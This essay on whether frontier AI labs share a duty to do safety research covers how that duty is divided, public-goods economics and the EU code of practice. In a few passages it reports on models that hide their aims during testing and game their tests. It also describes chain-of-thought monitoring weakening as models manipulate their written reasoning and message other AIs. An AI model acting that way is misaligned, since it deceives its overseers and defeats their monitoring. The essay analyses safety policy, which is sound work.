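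Schwenkenbecher accepts a version of the principle in which those best able to start joint action have the most stringent duty to do so, and each person's abilities also help determine what they should then contribute. The lab with the best safety researchers may not be the one whose invitation its rivals would accept, so one lab might have the main duty to do the research and another the main duty to bring the labs together.

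The contribution principle instead assigns the duty to those who helped create the danger, in proportion to their part in it. David Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) considers both principles, among others, for deciding who must fix a bad situation, and finds that none always takes priority.

The two principles often pick out the same lab, because the company with the most chips and the strongest models can usually do the most research and may also be adding the most danger. But a government with large computing centres and no frontier model of its own may be very able to help, though it has contributed little to the danger. xAI, which had two or three safety staff in Olson's rough count, would owe little research if the duty depended on its present safety team, but a good deal more if it depended on the risks of the models it builds.

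They also differ on when the duty ends. If a driver knocks down a wall and a neighbour rebuilds it, nobody needs to build the wall any more, but the driver still owes the neighbour for the work. Likewise, if one lab's models create a problem and a rival solves it, the first lab no longer has to look for a solution, but on the contribution principle it still owes part of the cost.

Schroeder draws a similar distinction for poverty. If people's need is enough to create a duty, the duty falls on every individual who can help, and a group duty does not lighten it. If the duty comes from having caused the hardship, failed to prevent it or accepted responsibility for it, it can belong to the group. The second case fits the labs fairly well, since they chose to build the systems that make the research necessary.

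A reasonable compromise is for those most able to do the research to do it, and for labs to pay for it according to how much they contribute to the risk. A lab with few safety researchers could then meet much of its duty by funding a rival or a university, as shipping nations fund the ice patrol, but it would still have to run the tests that only it can run.

### Whether outsiders can do the research

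Under the ability principle, the duty falls on the frontier labs only if others cannot do the work equally well. The labs' private models and compute can make it seem that only the labs can study the safety of frontier models.

Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) urges safety-minded staff to quit. If useful safety research were possible only inside those companies, following this advice would mean giving up the research. The advice could be right even if outsiders can't do everything insiders can, provided that staff can do enough good elsewhere or that staying would help their employer build dangerous systems faster.

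Much safety research already happens outside the labs. By the narrower of the two staff counts, more than nine in ten technical safety workers were outside Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Even if Anthropic had employed another 150, about two thirds would have worked outside all three companies. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, speed up safety research and that Bengio's group uses them. LawZero, a non-profit for which Bengio (2025) was recruiting that October, works on technical safeguards for AI systems.

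A lab can do some of this research without inspecting a rival's best model. Bengio proposes building "Scientist AIs", which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals, and using them to monitor AI agents. Critics reply that frontier capabilities are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that such a system might arrive too late to matter.

Outside researchers face other limits. A method that works on an open-weight model may fail on a stronger one that its developer keeps private. Outside researchers also depend on a lab for access to its internal data, and the lab can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Releasing more models openly would help them, but Bengio warns that users can strip out the safety training, and that nobody can stop malicious people from using a dangerous model once it is public.

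So people outside the frontier labs can do safety research too, although some of it requires the labs' cooperation, especially work on unreleased models and on how a lab trains them. The labs largely control how much they cooperate, so a lab that refuses outsiders access and then says that only it can do the research has helped to make that true. It should then either do the research or give outsiders access.

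If many safety researchers took Bengio's advice, much of the ability to do this work would move with them. A duty based on ability would move too, but the companies would keep any duty based on contribution and could meet part of it by funding the researchers' work elsewhere. The companies would also have fewer people to test and secure their own models, and outsiders could not fully replace them.

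### Staying unable, and racing to become able

A duty based on ability seems to reward labs for staying unable. A lab that never hires safety researchers can say that a rival is better placed to do the work. Wringe raises a similar problem for the view that a group has no actual duties until it is an agent. On that view, members could lighten their own load by keeping the group from becoming an agent, and would do nothing wrong. Wringe finds this implausible, and it is no more plausible that a lab does nothing wrong by choosing not to build a safety team.

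The remedy is to measure a lab's ability by what it could do with its resources. A start-up with few chips and little money may be unable to help much. One of the largest buyers of AI chips can hire researchers, so if it has very few, that is its choice. Aas's condition leads to the same result, because a lab that has prepared nothing is not ready to act if its rivals begin.

The ability principle gives the most capable lab a duty to do safety research, but it does not require any lab to become the most capable. A lab could still misuse the principle to excuse racing, by arguing that safety research requires the most advanced models and that it must therefore build them.

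People sometimes have a duty to become able to help, as in al-Ghazzali's example of towns short of physicians. But unlike studying medicine, building another frontier model may add to the danger that the research is supposed to reduce, and it may push rivals to move faster.

The argument for racing succeeds only if the extra safety research would prevent more harm than the extra competition would cause. The lab would also have to show that it could not do the same research on open-weight models or through an access agreement with an existing developer. Its case weakens as outsiders become able to do more of that research. It would also need some assurance that it would still do the research once it was ahead, when it could use the same chips to keep its lead.

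## Which safety work one lab can do for the others

A lab that is able and willing to do safety research for the whole industry might still do only part of what the industry needs. Other labs can use a test that it publishes, but its results from testing its own model are little evidence about theirs. Two of the argument's premises depend on this difference between tests and results. One is that only the outcome matters, not who produces it, and the other is that one capable lab can do enough.

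### How separate contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. The level of a best-shot good is set by the largest single contribution, and the level of a weakest-link good by the smallest. Suppose three labs contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort:

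| Rule | Shared benefit | At first | If the top lab goes from 9 to 10 | If the bottom lab goes from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work put into it, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can get in wherever the wall is lowest, only the lowest stretch matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter.

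The rule also affects how much people contribute. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more under the sum rule, and most under the best-shot rule. A builder who neglects the lowest stretch of wall exposes himself along with everyone else, and his neighbours cannot make up for it by building theirs higher. But if only the highest wall counts, everyone except its builder can stop work and lose nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory and strongly confirmed them.

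A weakest-link good, whose level is set by the smallest contribution, can still go unprovided. If nobody contributes, nobody gains by starting alone, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Varian shows that the level of safety depends on whoever gains least from it relative to its cost. With more participants, it is more likely that one has very little reason to make an effort.

The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to goods that benefit the whole world. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives a missile system for diverting an asteroid as an example of a best-shot good, because one country could build it and save everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because every country has to take part. Protecting the ozone layer is in between, since it takes the combined effort of most countries.

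Whether anyone would pay for the missiles is less clear. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, argues that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 25 years, the incentives would be so strong that the money would certainly be found. Anomaly is less confident, since each government would prefer to let another that could afford the missiles pay for them.

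Whether one provider will supply a good for everyone depends largely on whether the good is worth more to that provider than it costs. A country that could pay for asteroid defence would have good reason to do so alone, because the asteroid would destroy that country too. But a safety method might not be worth its cost to any single lab. If it costs 100 to develop and is worth 60 to each of five labs, it is worth 300 in total, but no lab would profit from developing it alone.

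### Discovering, applying, testing and reporting

Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot good. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, put the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe in the same category as asteroid defence. It was considering governments, not companies, and expected a serious attempt only if those governments were not racing each other. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the best-shot rule might fit basic advances in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system will behave as intended.

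The rule that one lab can meet the duty for all fits best once a lab has found a safety method, because a second discovery of the same method adds little except confidence that it works. Before then, nobody knows which lab will find the method, and several attempts may be better than one.

Applying the method to every model is more like a weakest-link good. If four labs install a reliable safeguard and the fifth does not, the fifth's model is as dangerous as before. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control because unsafe development in one place can create risks everywhere.

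The comparison needs two qualifications. First, Anomaly points out that slowing climate change is not a weakest-link good, because Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference. Likewise, a start-up's weak model cannot do the kind of harm that a frontier model might. Second, the risks from labs that could do such harm add up, so the most careless lab is not the only one that matters.

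Suppose five labs each release a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9 percent. If one lab eliminates its own risk, the total falls to about 3.9 percent. The remaining risk comes from the other four labs' models, so reducing it requires those labs to act, however careful the first lab is with its own model.

Each model also needs its own tests. Someone other than its developer can often run them, given enough access, but thorough tests of one lab's model do not make up for a missing test of another's.

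Incident reports are the clearest case of the sum rule. Each lab mainly sees accidents involving its own models. If five labs each see the same strange failure twice in a year, each may put it down to chance, while someone with all ten reports might recognise a pattern.

The European Union has a partial system for collecting such reports. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the deadlines, which include two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Developers must also analyse the cause in a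 later report.

These reports go to regulators, so they help other developers only if the AI Office passes on what it learns. The code requires developers to take account of anything the Office tells them, and of serious incidents and near misses involving similar models.

The fourth premise, that one capable lab can do enough, is therefore most plausible for discovery. A single lab might find a method that everyone needs, but it cannot install that method on models it does not control or report accidents it never saw.

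### The duty not to endanger others

Blomquist and colleagues worry that if people call AI safety as a whole a global public good, it may come to be seen as everybody's responsibility, and the leading developers may feel less pressure to act. At present it is natural to hold those developers and the states where they work responsible for safety. The paper recommends broad cooperation that leaves the leading developers fully accountable, but does not explain in detail how to combine the two.

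Producing knowledge about how to make AI safe is plausibly a collective duty, which one lab could meet for the others. But each lab also has a duty not to endanger other people with its own models. It owes this duty to the people those models could harm, and a rival can't meet it on the lab's behalf, however careful the rival is.

Tort law, which covers compensation for injuries and other wrongs, offers a useful comparison. Someone who carefully chooses an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence, but the law makes exceptions for what it calls non-delegable duties. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver hit another car when her brakes failed. A mechanic had overhauled them badly about three months earlier, and she had no reason to suspect a problem. The California Supreme Court still held her liable because she could not transfer her responsibility for safe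 brakes to the mechanic.

The term is slightly misleading, because the driver could delegate the work, as most drivers should, but not the responsibility for it. Similarly, a lab can hire outside testers or use a monitor that a rival designed. If the testers miss something or the monitor fails, the lab still has to answer for the harm its model does. This is a moral comparison, and courts may or may not treat AI developers the same way.

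Research is different because once one lab discovers a method, its rivals no longer need to discover it. Rivals that use the method are therefore not delegating anything to that lab.

Varian's analysis gives an economic reason for holding each lab to a standard of its own. Where safety depends on the weakest link, he finds that a negligence rule works better than making people pay for any failure regardless of how careful they were, which is generally not enough. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a level of due care, and anyone who falls below it must pay for others' losses. If everyone else meets the standard, each person does best by meeting it too, and an exceptional effort by one participant would be wasted.

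Both duties apply when the knowledge needed to make a model safe does not exist yet. Suppose nobody can tell whether a certain kind of model hides its aims during testing. A lab that wants to release such a model could do the research itself or wait for somebody else to do it, but either way it has to hold the model back until the research is done. The EU code similarly lets a developer go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

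A lab that relies on other labs' research must wait for it. If it refuses to wait, it cannot say that the missing research was another lab's job. The second premise, that only the result matters, is true of knowledge, but it does not excuse a lab from making its own models safe.

Separating the duties also removes much of the danger that Blomquist and colleagues describe, because everyone can share responsibility for knowledge while each developer remains responsible for its own models. Their paper is more useful as a guide to the kinds of safety work than as evidence about labs. It concentrates on states, relies largely on analogies with climate change, nuclear safety and public health, and deliberately recommends no specific policy. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies will underinvest in safety because rivals share the benefits, but they do not measure by how much.

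### Whether the research reaches other labs

One lab's research helps the others only if the lab shares it, it works on their models, and they use it. Losses at each stage compound. If a lab publishes 80 percent of its useful results, half of those work on a rival's models, and the rival adopts half of the ones that work, the rival benefits from only 20 percent of the lab's useful results.

The first loss occurs because labs do not publish everything. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees and the press. A former OpenAI engineer wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company did publish most of its work on extreme risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

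The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Two researchers at Anthropic described a freer policy but said teams weighed the value of publishing against the effort. All these accounts are more than a year old, and a few conversations are not enough to tell how much research each lab withholds.

The post calls it "safety hoarding" when a lab holds back important safety research for commercial reasons. It suggests several possible motives:

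- A lab may want customers to see it as the only safe one.
- It may expect stricter regulation and want to be the first that can comply.
- If a safety technique is too expensive to use, publishing it would invite the question of why the lab does not use it.
- Describing a danger without a solution is bad publicity.

The post acknowledges that its discussion of motives is speculative and says that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work. But there is a precedent in the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 study cited in the post, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who worked in that industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage, which was one reason their companies were reluctant to share crash data.

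Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a working method for getting past a public model's safeguards would help criminals, and publishing an early, uncertain result could cause a false alarm. Models may also pick up bad behaviour by training on papers that describe it.

Safety results are hardest to share when they also make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think labs can share some work with little risk of advancing capabilities, including incident-response procedures, tools that detect harmful output, and shutdown mechanisms. Research on aligning models with human intentions is harder to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to align models and then made commercial chatbots possible.

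Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety knowledge usually spreads eventually, because the field has a tradition of open publication. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the forum post also said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. But if a method reaches a rival lab six months late, it cannot protect the people who used that lab's model in the meantime.

If a lab withholds a safety result, even for a good reason, other labs still have a duty to do that work. Sharing the result with them privately might release them from it. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the forum post, the public description of the agreement does not mention sharing methods for dealing with those threats.

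### When an assessment of one model holds for another

A method may work well on one model and fail on the next. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is much less useful on a model whose reasoning is hard for people to follow. Findings about a particular model are even harder to apply to other models.

The EU code has a detailed rule on when a developer may rely on an earlier assessment. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this rule, and Meta is not on the list.

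The developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. A model could therefore qualify for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of biological weapons. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, a model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or its risks have been through the code's full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
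2. The developer that wants to rely on it knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks. The developer may ignore small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
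3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a materially higher risk.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for what it does not know about the reference model.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer does not have to arrange tests by independent evaluators for that risk, or give them access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

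In most cases, a lab can rely only on its own earlier work. In principle, it could use a rival's model as the reference, but the code presumes that a developer knows enough only about its own models and those for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the trained parameters. OpenAI does not have that information about Anthropic's private models.

A new frontier model will also usually fail the benchmark condition, because labs build these models to score higher than earlier ones. The rule therefore saves work mainly on smaller or less advanced models. Like a ship's master who receives a distress signal, a developer needs specific information before it can do less, and that information is hardest to get for frontier models, which matter most.

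### Whether other labs use it

A rival may understand a published method, know that it would work, and still not use it. Monitoring like OpenAI's, for example, uses chips that a competitor may want for training. A lab also needs people who can install the method properly. The forum post mentions that secrecy could help here, because labs forced to do their own safety research end up with teams that understand it better.

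Uneven adoption could even make things worse. Suppose researchers keep publishing safeguards that slow development, and no government requires them. Reckless labs ignore the safeguards and pull ahead of the careful labs that adopt them. The reckless labs then attract more investment and use their stronger models to improve the next ones faster. The most advanced lab ends up being more reckless than it would have been if nobody had published the safeguards.

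The argument's weakest assumption is that more safety means slower progress. Even a reckless lab would want safety methods that also improve its product, such as a reliable way to stop a model from gaming its tests. The more careful labs have also kept up with their rivals so far. The argument is much stronger for safeguards that are expensive and bring in no customers. Publishing them may mostly help labs that were already careful, unless something other than the market makes the rest adopt them.

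If a rival ignores a working method that it has enough compute to use, the rival is at fault, and the lab that published the method has no further research to do on that problem. But if rivals reject the method because it uses too much compute, somebody still has to find one that uses less. Any capable lab could do that research for the others.

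## How much safety research is enough

A lab that does safety research for the others releases them from the duty only when it has done enough. Everyone on a beach can see when the swimmer is safe, but safety research has no such visible end, so the third premise needs a standard for how much research is enough. The standard matters long before anyone meets it, because it affects how much research each lab has reason to do.

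### When the labs know how much they need

A threshold public good is a shared benefit that nobody gets until total contributions reach a certain level. A bridge is one example, since one that stops halfway across the river is no use to anyone.

Suppose five labs will each lose 50 unless they complete 100 units of safety research between them, and each unit costs 1. If every lab does 20 units, each pays 20 and avoids the loss. If the others still did 20, a lab that did 19 would save 1 but lose 50, and a lab that did 21 would pay for an unnecessary unit. So 20 units each is an equilibrium.

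All five labs doing no research is also an equilibrium. If four do none, the fifth would have to pay 100 to avoid a loss of 50, so it does none either.

With most public goods, someone who contributes slightly less still gets nearly all the benefit, so free-riding is tempting. A known threshold removes that temptation as long as the others do their part. The labs still have to coordinate. They all prefer contributing 20 units each to no one contributing, but each has to be confident that the others will contribute. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that if avoiding the threshold is worth enough to every country, the danger itself can keep them in a treaty.

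None of these five labs would pay for all the research alone, because it would cost twice what each lab stands to lose. A lab with 120 at stake would pay the full 100 if it had to, and then the other four wouldn't need to contribute.

### When they do not know

Now suppose the labs know only that the threshold lies between 60 and 140, with every value equally likely. The average is still 100, but they need 140 units, or 28 each, to be sure of avoiding the loss. Once they have done 60, each further unit raises their chance of avoiding it by 1/80. That increase is worth 50/80, or 0.625, to a lab that would lose 50, which is less than the 1 the lab spends on the unit. The same unit is worth 3.125 to all five labs together.

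The labs as a group would do best to pay for all 140 units, but each lab gains by cutting back. If one lab drops out while the other four do 28 units each, the total is 112, and there is a 35 percent chance that this is too little. The lab that dropped out has an expected loss of 17.5 but saves 28. Every other lab can reason in the same way, and the only equilibrium is for no lab to do any research. Each lab then loses 50, although all five could have been safe by spending 28 each.

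The labs would have reason to keep paying if they could narrow the range to 50 units or less, for example to between 75 and 125, because an extra unit would then be worth at least its cost to the lab that paid for it. The same would be true without narrowing the range if each lab stood to lose 80 or more.

That second possibility matters because an AI disaster could destroy a lab and kill the people who run it. If labs took such a loss fully into account, not knowing the threshold might hardly affect them. But a lab will discount the loss by how unlikely it thinks the disaster is. If it puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent even when the research falls short, it will treat a loss of 1,000 as a loss of 50.

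Uncertainty about the threshold also makes it less likely that one lab will do the work for everyone. The lab with 120 at stake would pay 100 to reach a known threshold, but not 140 to be sure of reaching an unknown one. Paying for only part of the range would leave it even worse off.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups of six would reach a known target. Each player had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

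*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats that version and reports that most groups missed the target. Missing it was reasonable when the risk was 10 percent, because a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 for a player who paid a fair share in a successful group. At the highest risk, 90 percent, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep only €4. Those groups knew the target and had good reason to reach it, but only about half did.

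Unlike that game, the one in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) let players announce their intentions. Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, and everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

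When players knew they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one player caused the failure by buying far fewer chips than promised. When players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, no group avoided the loss, and the average group bought 77 chips, compared with 151 when the threshold was known. All ten groups succeeded when players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

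Players' statements were also less reliable when they didn't know the threshold. These players proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than players who knew it, but 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged. Labs' statements about how much safety research the world needs may be similarly poor evidence of how much they will do.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same game to test how much uncertainty players could tolerate. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 gives a limit of about 15.8 chips, by the same reasoning that gives the five labs a limit of 50 units. Cooperation should therefore survive an uncertainty range of 10 chips and fail at 20.

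| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of success. With a range of 20 chips, every group failed.

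Labs make repeated decisions about research, so a repeated game is a closer comparison. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player had $40 and made pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss on average, compared with 42 percent for groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

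The gap between those figures overstates how much uncertainty encouraged free-riding. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group facing the wide range would have done best by giving about $107 in total, though it would still have been more likely to fail than succeed. The groups gave $101 on average, so they gave nearly as much as was worthwhile. In this game, every dollar, including the first, improved a group's odds, whereas a group in Magdeburg that bought fewer than 100 chips had no chance of success.

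Other groups started with the wide range and learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132. Their chance of success was 61 percent. With only ten groups in each version, that improvement over 42 percent was not statistically significant, but their contributions in the second half were significantly higher. Narrowing the range only to between $84 and $156 did not help. Even with the better information, only two of the ten groups gave the average of $22 per player that would have guaranteed success.

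Who contributes at the start can also affect who contributes later. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a computer made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players could then choose how much to give, those who had paid nothing still gave much less than the others, although the chance to make pledges greatly improved the results. Likewise, if one lab does most of the safety research at first, its rivals might get used to doing less.

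These results all come from experiments in which people played for small sums and did not compete for customers. An AI lab that pays for safety research may fall behind a rival that does not, which would make cooperation harder than it was in the experiments. When the target was known, no single player had enough money to reach it, so the experiments did not test whether one very capable player would reach it for everyone.

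### What could count as enough

AI safety may have no threshold, because each useful result might make a disaster a little less likely. That gives a lab the same incentives as an unknown threshold. Each lab in the five-lab example has the same reason to contribute whether one more unit has a 1 in 80 chance of being decisive or is certain to remove 1/80 of the danger. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) show that the prospects for cooperation depend heavily on how risk falls as contributions rise. If it falls smoothly, there is no natural point at which research is enough, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

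One simple standard would be a fixed amount of money or compute. A single rich lab could provide it for everyone, and outsiders could check that it had. But an amount that looks large when the labs agree on it can soon become small relative to their budgets, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute did. Spending the full amount also does not guarantee that the research works.

A requirement set as a share of each lab's effort, like the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues proposed, would grow as the labs grew. It is a better test of whether a lab is doing its part than of whether enough safety research has been done. A lab with a research budget of $9 billion would have to spend $3 billion on safety, and a lab with $900 million would have to spend $300 million, even if both faced the same unsolved problem. If every lab owes a third of its own budget, the duty is also no longer collective,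 because one lab's spending can't release another from it.

The labs' own policies come closer to requiring evidence that a given model is safe. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum says that some developers specify in advance which capabilities would create intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. An example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The EU code also works this way. By this standard, the labs have done enough research when they can use it to show that the model they want to build or release is acceptably safe.

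Only this standard directly concerns results, but it depends on who judges the evidence. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess the catastrophic risks its models pose, given their capabilities and the company's precautions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR could ask Anthropic about that evidence, but a rival deciding whether Anthropic had done enough for both of them would have much less information.

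A lab may also have reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's earlier policy required expensive precautions, or even a pause, when a model reached a capability threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic justified changing the policy partly on the grounds that it gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

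Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap. Anthropic could therefore reach every goal on its roadmap while the industry still fell short of what Anthropic thinks is necessary.

### A standard that rises with capability

Evidence that one model is safe does not show that a more capable successor will be, so labs will probably need more safety research as their models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On his view, how much research is enough depends on the speed of development, so present research might be enough for a lab that moved slowly.

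In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan would require safeguards before each increase in capability. Pachocki had suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

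Anthropic's chief science officer responded within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan supported shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A limit on loss could therefore lead labs to put more effort into that stage, which would keep raising capability without breaching the limit.

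Limits of this kind could give labs a known threshold even though the natural one is unknown. Suppose the next generation of models is worth 50 to each of the five labs, and none may build it until they have together completed 100 units of research. Each lab then has the same reason to do its 20 units as it had when everyone knew where the danger began. Milinski and colleagues found in a later experiment that an interim target halfway through the game modestly raised the chance of reaching the final one. But the rule works only if labs cannot go ahead without the research. They would also have little reason to do more than the limit required, even if the true danger began earlier.

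If more capable models require more safety knowledge, one lab can meet the duty for all only temporarily. The labs have done enough as long as their total usable safety knowledge is at least the amount needed for the models they are building. If current models need 100 units and one lab brings the total to 100, no lab owes more research for now. If the next generation needs 150, the labs are 50 units short as soon as one of them sets out to build it, and they owe more research again.

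Old research can also lose its value. OpenAI has mainly checked how its models behave in new situations by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's evaluations show this monitoring becoming steadily less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, they are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. In the formula, K shrinks while R(c) grows.

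Even a lab's own goals tend to change. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching several ambitious safety research projects, and replaced it with more detailed goals for running them. It is much easier to tell when a project has launched than when its research is complete.

The duty could still end permanently in two ways. If the labs stopped building more capable models, R(c) would stop rising, and their safety research could eventually reach it. If safety knowledge advanced at a rate the labs couldn't affect, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh assume in one model, they could stay within the standard only by slowing down.

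The other way to end the duty would be to find a method that keeps working however capable models become. Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. Some people hope that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, would produce such a breakthrough. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledges it does not yet know how to get all the way to an aligned version of this process safely. A lab that relied on recursive self-improvement to end the duty would first have to build systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

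Labs can do more safety research and still end up further from having done enough. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. If a lab adds 30 units of safety knowledge while building a model that raises the amount needed by 40, the industry ends up 10 units further behind.

It is also hard to apply the jurists' rule that someone is released from a collective duty if they reasonably believe others have met it. A lab cannot reasonably believe that others have done enough safety research without some idea of how much its next model needs. Pachocki warns that it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable models are, so a lab's estimate of the research needed may become less certain just as more depends on it.

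A rising standard affects labs unequally. If existing research is enough for last year's best models, a lab only now building a comparable model may owe no further research, although it must still apply what others have found and test its own model. The leading lab's next model has no such predecessor, so unless outsiders or rivals have already worked out how to make it safe, the lab must do that research itself or wait until someone else has.

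## Free-riding and the volunteer's dilemma

A lab that needs safety research can do it or wait for someone else to. Waiting is tempting because research usually benefits many people who did not pay for it. Economists have estimated how much of the benefit goes to the firm that funds the research, and game theorists have worked out what happens when several players each hope that another will act.

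### What a firm gains from its own research

The private return to research is what the firm that pays for it gains. The social return also includes what everyone else gains. When the social return is much higher than the private one, firms turn down projects that would be well worth doing for society.

The difference is hard to measure because other firms can learn from one firm's research but may also lose customers to that firm. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by looking at which US firms patent in similar technologies, and so can learn from each other, and which sell in the same markets, and so can take each other's customers. The learning effect was much larger, and the social return was at least twice the private return.

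Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with more firms and with data up to 2015:

| Estimate | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 2013 | 20.7% | 55.0% |
| Lucking and colleagues, 2019 | 13.6% | 57.7% |

In the newer estimate, the private return is about a quarter of the social return. Both calculations are rough, because they treat all firms as equal in size and equally connected to one another.

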